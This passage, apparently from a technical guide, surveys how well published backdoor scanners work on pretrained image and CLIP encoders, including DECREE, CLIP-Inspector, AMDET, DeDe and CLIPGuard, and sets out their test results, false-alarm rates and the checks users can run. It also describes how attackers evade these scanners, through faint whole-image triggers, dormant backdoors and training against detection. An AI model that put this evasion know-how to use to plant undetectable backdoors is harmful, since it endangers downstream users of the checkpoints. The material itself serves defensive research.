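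The tests let the attacker use the defended model's own weights. This is the right assumption for a published checkpoint, because anyone can download the resistant version and attack that instead of the original. An attacker who has only the checkpoint and attacks a model fine-tuned from it should usually do worse than these tests suggest.

Resistance to one kind of image change may not extend to others. Huang and colleagues found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders were less vulnerable to the faint perturbations used in training than to visible patches or to perturbations that were small overall but exceeded the limit on some pixels. In the AdvEncoder experiments, adversarial training of a SimCLR encoder slightly weakened the faint perturbation but did not affect the patch. The perturbation worked again once the attacker raised the limit.

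A user who downloads an attack-resistant encoder and fine-tunes it on ordinary images may also lose some of the protection. As with a backdoor, how much is lost depends on how far the weights move and on the angle between two gradients, here those of the losses on clean and attacked images. A linear probe avoids part of the problem because it leaves the encoder unchanged. Wang and colleagues report gains for zero-shot use, before any further training, so their results do not show how much protection would remain after full fine-tuning.

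Users can defend against these attacks by including adversarial examples in their own training, but that training has to update the encoder. In the AdvCLIP experiments, Zhou and colleagues applied adversarial training only to the layers on top of a frozen CLIP model. For ViT-B/16 on one dataset, the adversarial patch lowered the score for finding texts that match an image by 66 points before this training and by 77 points after it.

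## Tests of tools that detect backdoored checkpoints and inputs

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal a backdoor, so researchers have built tools that search for one. Some examine a checkpoint, and others examine each image sent to a deployed model. Most checkpoint tools need the model's weights and a set of clean images or texts, and some also need a second model that the user trusts. A few of the image tools need only the model's outputs.

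All these tools look for the effects of a trigger, so a clean scan is not evidence that a checkpoint is safe from training data leaks or adversarial examples.

### Trigger inversion with DECREE

Neural Cleanse, an early scanner for ordinary classifiers, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

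A downloaded encoder has no classes for a scanner to check. The user can train a classifier on top of it and scan that, but the result depends on the classifier's labels. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor whose target was a photograph of the digit one, then trained three classifiers on the encoder. Neural Cleanse gave the house-number classifier an anomaly score of 2.18, just above the threshold of 2 for flagging a backdoor. The classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs scored only 1.23 and 1.49, because neither had a label for the digit. The backdoor posed little danger to those two classifiers, but the next user of the encoder would have wrongly concluded from their scans that it was clean.

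Feng and colleagues' own tool, DECREE, scans the encoder without labels. It relies on a trigger making the embeddings of unrelated images alike, an effect that Carlini and Terzis measured with their z-score. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to 1,024 small photographs raised the average similarity of their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same pattern raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

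The user doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE searches for any small pattern with the same effect:

1. It starts with a random pattern $t$ and a mask $a$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
2. It adds the pattern to a batch of clean images and computes their embeddings.
3. It adjusts the pattern and mask to make the embeddings more alike, while keeping the mask as small as possible.
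4. It measures the final mask as a share of the image and flags the encoder if the share is below 10%.

With $x'$ for an image $x$ after the change, $x'_i=(1-a_i)x_i+a_it_i$ at pixel $i$. For an image of $P$ pixels, the search is

$$\min_{a,t}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}a_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad \operatorname{mean}_{x,z}\cos\left(f_V(x'),f_V(z')\right)>0.99$$

where $x$ and $z$ are clean images from the batch. A clean encoder can also produce nearly identical embeddings if the pattern covers enough of every picture, so the size of the pattern is what matters. In one example with CLIP, the search ended with a pattern covering 16.7% of the image for a clean encoder and 5.4% for a backdoored one. The real trigger covered about 1%, so DECREE had not recovered it exactly, but it didn't need to.

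Feng and colleagues ran DECREE on 444 encoders, 333 of them backdoored.

| Encoders | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on images alone | 261 of 261 | 2 of 87 |
| CLIP, with a picture as the target | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, with captions as the target | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

All three misses came from attacks in the style of Carlini and Terzis. Captions about one class vary slightly, so triggered images cluster less tightly around them than around a single picture.

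These rates probably overstate how well the tool works. Feng and colleagues included attacks that targeted a picture only if the backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time, and they set a minimum z-score for attacks that targeted captions. All the CLIP encoders also started from a single ResNet-50 released by OpenAI, so the absence of false alarms among them is weak evidence about other CLIP models.

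DECREE took only 15 to 20 seconds to run on small encoders. It still separated clean encoders from backdoored ones when the images it used came from a different dataset than the encoder's training data. This matters for OpenAI's models, whose training data are private.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep the embeddings of images containing the trigger further apart. In Feng and colleagues' test, this enlarged the pattern DECREE recovered to 14% of the image, enough to escape detection, but lowered the attack success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%. An attacker who can submit several images could still find such a backdoor useful.

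DECREE's more serious weakness is that it assumes a trigger is a small patch. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail on triggers that cover the whole image. It missed Liu and Zhang's backdoored LLaVA encoder, whose trigger is a faint change to every pixel. They had also trained that encoder to be harder to detect, so the form of the trigger may not be the only reason.

### CLIP-Inspector and faint triggers

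Scanning the encoders will miss a backdoor that is outside them. In Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, both encoders are genuine and the backdoor is in the small network that generates prompts. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner designed for this case. It tests the complete classifier, so the backdoor can be in any part of it.

The user needs the weights, a list of classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images that do not belong to those classes. For each class $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for one faint change $\delta$ that makes the model choose $c$ for all of these unrelated pictures:

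$$\min_{\delta}\ \operatorname{mean}_x\left[\max_{k\neq c}s_k(x+\delta)-s_c(x+\delta)\right]\qquad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\tfrac{4}{255}$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the description of class $k$. The bracketed term is negative when $c$ has a higher similarity than every other class. Unlike DECREE, the search can change the whole image but limits how much each pixel's value can change.

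Such a change can also fool a clean model, as the universal perturbations described earlier do, so CLIP-Inspector compares the classes. It scores a class highly if the recovered change works often and the search reached a low loss, then flags the model if one class scores at least two standard deviations above the average.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. It classified 47 correctly, missed two backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model. Two older scanners, which search for patches or a few altered pixels, did much worse. The probability of rating a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.687 for the better of the older scanners and 0.495 for the other, Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing.

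One false alarm among ten clean models is a rate of 10%, but with so few models the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The mistakes occurred on aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where the models also distinguished ordinary classes poorly.

The flagging rule also fails on tasks with few classes. With $n$ classes, a class can score at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the average, which happens when all the other classes score equally. The maximum is 7 for 50 classes but only 1 for two classes, as in the tumour task described earlier, so the default rule can never flag a model for that task. A user with fewer than five classes would have to add spare class names or choose a different rule, and Jindal and colleagues tested neither.

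The recovered change also helps repair a backdoored model. Jindal and colleagues added it to labelled images, kept the correct labels and briefly continued training. The table shows averages over the ten datasets for the four main attacks.

| Attack | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai et al.'s BadCLIP | 98.48% | 7.61% | 81.76% | 81.35% |
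| Second picture blended in | 99.73% | 7.64% | 81.69% | 81.69% |
| Sparse, faint trigger (SIBA) | 66.30% | 5.76% | 75.91% | 77.93% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 92.99% | 5.27% | 82.08% | 82.11% |

The repair brought every attack success rate below 10% and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Unlike the scan, it requires a small labelled dataset.

Jindal and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore near copies. The recovered changes then worked about 20% less often, but the scanner still detected the backdoors reliably. This training weakened the attack more than the scanner, lowering the real trigger's attack success rate to 64.35%.

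CLIP-Inspector also detected a backdoor in the image encoder in a small test with three blended triggers. Scanning 50 classes takes less than an hour on one powerful graphics processor. At that speed, a thousand classes could take most of a day.

### Text encoders and a clean reference

Image scanners can't find a trigger made of words. Searching for one is harder than searching for an image trigger because words come from a fixed list and can't change gradually as pixel values can. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

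Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, avoid this with a scanner called AMDET, which searches for a list of numbers that behaves like a new word. AMDET inserts the list at the start of ordinary texts and adjusts the numbers. The search relies on a side effect of backdoors in text encoders. When a text contains the trigger, the encoder's attention concentrates on it, and the internal representations of all the tokens become similar.

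AMDET looks for an insertion that produces this similarity, changes the meaning of the whole text and makes the suspect encoder's output differ from that of a clean reference model. The reference can be the official release on which the suspect version is based. AMDET needs this reference, and found none of the backdoors in a test without it. The user also needs about 4,000 sample texts, which a language model can write.

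When Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's own CLIP text encoder, they found an insertion that overrode the rest of the text. With it, an image generator using that encoder drew nearly the same picture whatever else the text described. They consider this a natural weakness, similar to a universal perturbation, rather than evidence of tampering. The insertion may not match any real word, so an attacker who can only type text might be unable to use it.

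A scanner that flagged every such weakness would misclassify clean models as backdoored, so AMDET examines how the loss changes around the solution it has found. The loss forms a smooth bowl near a planted backdoor but is irregular near a natural weakness.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 3,600 models, half of them backdoored and half fine-tuned on clean data. For CLIP, it detected about 91% of the backdoored models, and the reported precision implies that it flagged about 13% of the clean ones. Precision was lower in a smaller set of CLIP tests with apparently the same settings. If half of those models were clean, AMDET flagged about 31% of the clean ones. For SigLIP, a similar model from Google, it flagged no clean models but missed a fifth of the backdoored ones.

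The tests of AMDET covered only triggers that replace the meaning of any text with the attacker's target. AMDET might therefore miss BadTextTower, which affects only texts about cars.

### Checking images in use

People who can access a CLIP model only through an online service can't scan its weights, but they can check the images they send or receive.

BDetCLIP compares each image with contrasting text prompts and flags it if the similarities change unusually little between prompts. The reasoning is that a trigger dominates the image's embedding, so the wording of a class description has less effect on the similarities. The method works only in systems that use the text encoder.

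*DeDe* (Hou et al., 2025) detects backdoored inputs using only the image encoder. It trains a decoder to reconstruct images from their embeddings, then compares each reconstruction with the original. If a trigger has moved the embedding of a dog photo close to that of a banana photo, the reconstruction should look little like the dog. The user needs clean images to train the decoder.

CLIPGuard, the method in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, tries to remove the trigger from the image. It divides the image into squares, covers one square at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. It then outlines the objects or patches in the area where covering a square moved the embedding most, and paints over each one to match its surroundings. It keeps each change if the change moves the embedding and weakens the image's match with the model's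 top labels.

On STL-10, a dataset of everyday objects, CLIPGuard cut the average attack success rate of four older attacks from 98.41% to 3.22%. Against Liang et al.'s BadCLIP, it cut the rate from 98.23% to 3.34%. CLIPGuard needs only embeddings and similarity scores, and takes about 0.16 seconds per image.

CLIPGuard lowered average accuracy on clean images from 90.04% to 83.95%, perhaps because the most influential part of a normal photograph is often the object itself. If one image in 10,000 carried a trigger, CLIPGuard would prevent about one error in every 10,000 images and cause about 600 new ones. It is better suited to images from untrusted sources, or to decisions where a successful attack would be much worse than an ordinary mistake.

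CLIPGuard looks for local triggers, yet it removed 94% of the effect of a trigger blended over the whole image, and the paper does not explain how. The paper's second dataset has ten classes chosen to be easy, but the undefended models labelled only about 58% of clean images correctly. In the comparison on Liang et al.'s BadCLIP, two rival defences have the same attack success rate on both datasets, which suggests a copying error.

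### Why scans miss dormant backdoors

Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It cannot find a dormant backdoor in the released weights, however good the search, because even the attacker's own trigger has no effect on them yet.

Seven defences failed against the dormant CLIP backdoor of Li and colleagues. Five were detectors, including Neural Cleanse, and the other two were training or repair methods.

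Yang and colleagues tested three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, and three repair tools on BadBone and found them "largely ineffective". BadBone also complicates the advice to scan after adaptation. The user's prompt learning does not change the weights, so a second scan of the weights alone would examine the same model. The user has to scan the whole system with the learned border in place.

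Jin and colleagues give the most detailed results, having tested seven tools against the Poison-then-Hide attack. The tests used aerial photographs and mostly ResNet-50. Without any defence, the attack success rate on ResNet-50 after fine-tuning was 87.05%.

| Tool | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Scans a classifier | Flagged 0 of 5 models before fine-tuning and 1 of 5 after |
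| DECREE | Scans an encoder | Flagged 0 of 5 before and 0 of 5 after |
| CLIP-Inspector | Scans and repairs a CLIP classifier | Flagged 5 of 5 CLIP models and cut the ASR to 2.15% |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious images | Rejected 79% of clean images with ResNet-50 and 89% with CLIP |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes units that clean images rarely activate | Cut the ASR to 20.13%, but it rose to 47.63% after more clean training |
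| MIMIC | Retrains the encoder to match a clean reference | Cut the ASR below 4%, but it rose to between 7% and 47% after more clean training |
| MARTINI | Recovers a trigger and retrains with correct labels | ASR of 81.50% after more clean training |

Even Neural Cleanse's one success was probably an accident, because the attacker's actual target was not among the five classes the tool ranked as most suspicious.

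Scanning after fine-tuning was therefore not enough for Neural Cleanse and DECREE to detect the backdoor. The backdoor was active by then, but both tools look for small patches, and this trigger is a faint change to the whole image. CLIP-Inspector probably succeeded because it searches for that kind of change. Jin and colleagues had to adapt it to their setting. They apparently ran it after fine-tuning, since the repaired models labelled 95.07% of clean images correctly and the released models could not do the task at all.

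The reported tests of CLIP-Inspector include no scans of clean CLIP models, so we don't know how often it would have flagged those. They also don't include the attack success rate after further training of the repaired models, although clean training partly restored the backdoor after Fine-Pruning and MIMIC. A user who repairs a model and then trains it further should scan it again.

A scan after adaptation also needs to check only the user's own labels, because a backdoor can harm the user only if its target is among them. It covers anything added during adaptation as well, such as the poisoned prompts in Bai et al.'s BadCLIP.

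### Most flagged checkpoints are clean

Nobody knows how many public checkpoints have backdoors, but they are probably rare, and this changes what a positive result means. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 is bad and that a scanner catches 95% of bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 checkpoints:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
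| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged checkpoints, or about 2%, are backdoored. This share depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. It would hardly change if the scanner caught every backdoored checkpoint, but it would rise to 16% if the scanner flagged only 0.5% of clean ones.

If one in 1,000 checkpoints were backdoored and DECREE performed as well as it did in Feng and colleagues' tests, about 5% of the encoders it flagged would be backdoored. At the rates measured for AMDET on CLIP, the figure would be less than 1%.

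A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further. A second scanner helps most if it works differently, since tools that search for the same kind of pattern are likely to make the same mistakes. A user can also choose another checkpoint, which is easy if several suit the task.

How much a negative scan result lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on the kind of attack. In the example, a checkpoint that passes has a 0.005% chance of being backdoored, down from 0.1%. That figure applies only to types of backdoor that the scanner catches 95% of the time. If the scanner never catches dormant backdoors, passing the scan leaves their probability practically unchanged.

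### Checks a user can make

The easiest precautions, described earlier, are downloading from the original publisher, checking the file's hash and using a safe file format. These help protect against malicious uploads like those found on Hugging Face, but they don't detect poisoned training data or weights that the publisher altered.

A scan before adaptation is worth running because ordinary backdoors are already active, and DECREE detected nearly all of the strong patch backdoors in its tests. This scan is most likely to miss faint or dormant backdoors. The scan after adaptation should cover the complete system and look for faint changes as well as patches. The best evidence for this is that CLIP-Inspector succeeded on all five Poison-then-Hide models, though this is a small sample from one attack.

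For comparison, the user can fine-tune a trusted checkpoint on the same data and scan both models. A pattern that causes errors in both is more likely to be a shared natural weakness than a planted backdoor. This doubles the amount of training, and the comparison fails if the trusted checkpoint has the same backdoor.

Users can also add patterns to their own test images and count how many predictions switch to one class. This flip rate is a better measure than the ordinary ASR, especially with few classes. Good candidates are patterns recovered by a scan and the universal perturbations that Huang and colleagues released for testing. In the BadBone tests, the real trigger worked almost every time on backdoored models and far less often on clean ones, so testing with the right pattern clearly distinguishes them. That pattern is hard to find because an attacker can train a model to ignore near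 copies of the trigger.

Once the system is in use, a sudden rise in one label is easy to notice, but an attacker who uses the trigger only once or twice will probably not change the label counts noticeably. People can also check a sample of the predictions an attacker would most want, such as "no tumour". Tools such as CLIPGuard can screen images from strangers, provided that the user first measures how many ordinary images the tools spoil. DeDe's results on Poison-then-Hide show why this measurement is needed, since the trigger still worked 95.56% of the time among the few ResNet-50 images DeDe let through.
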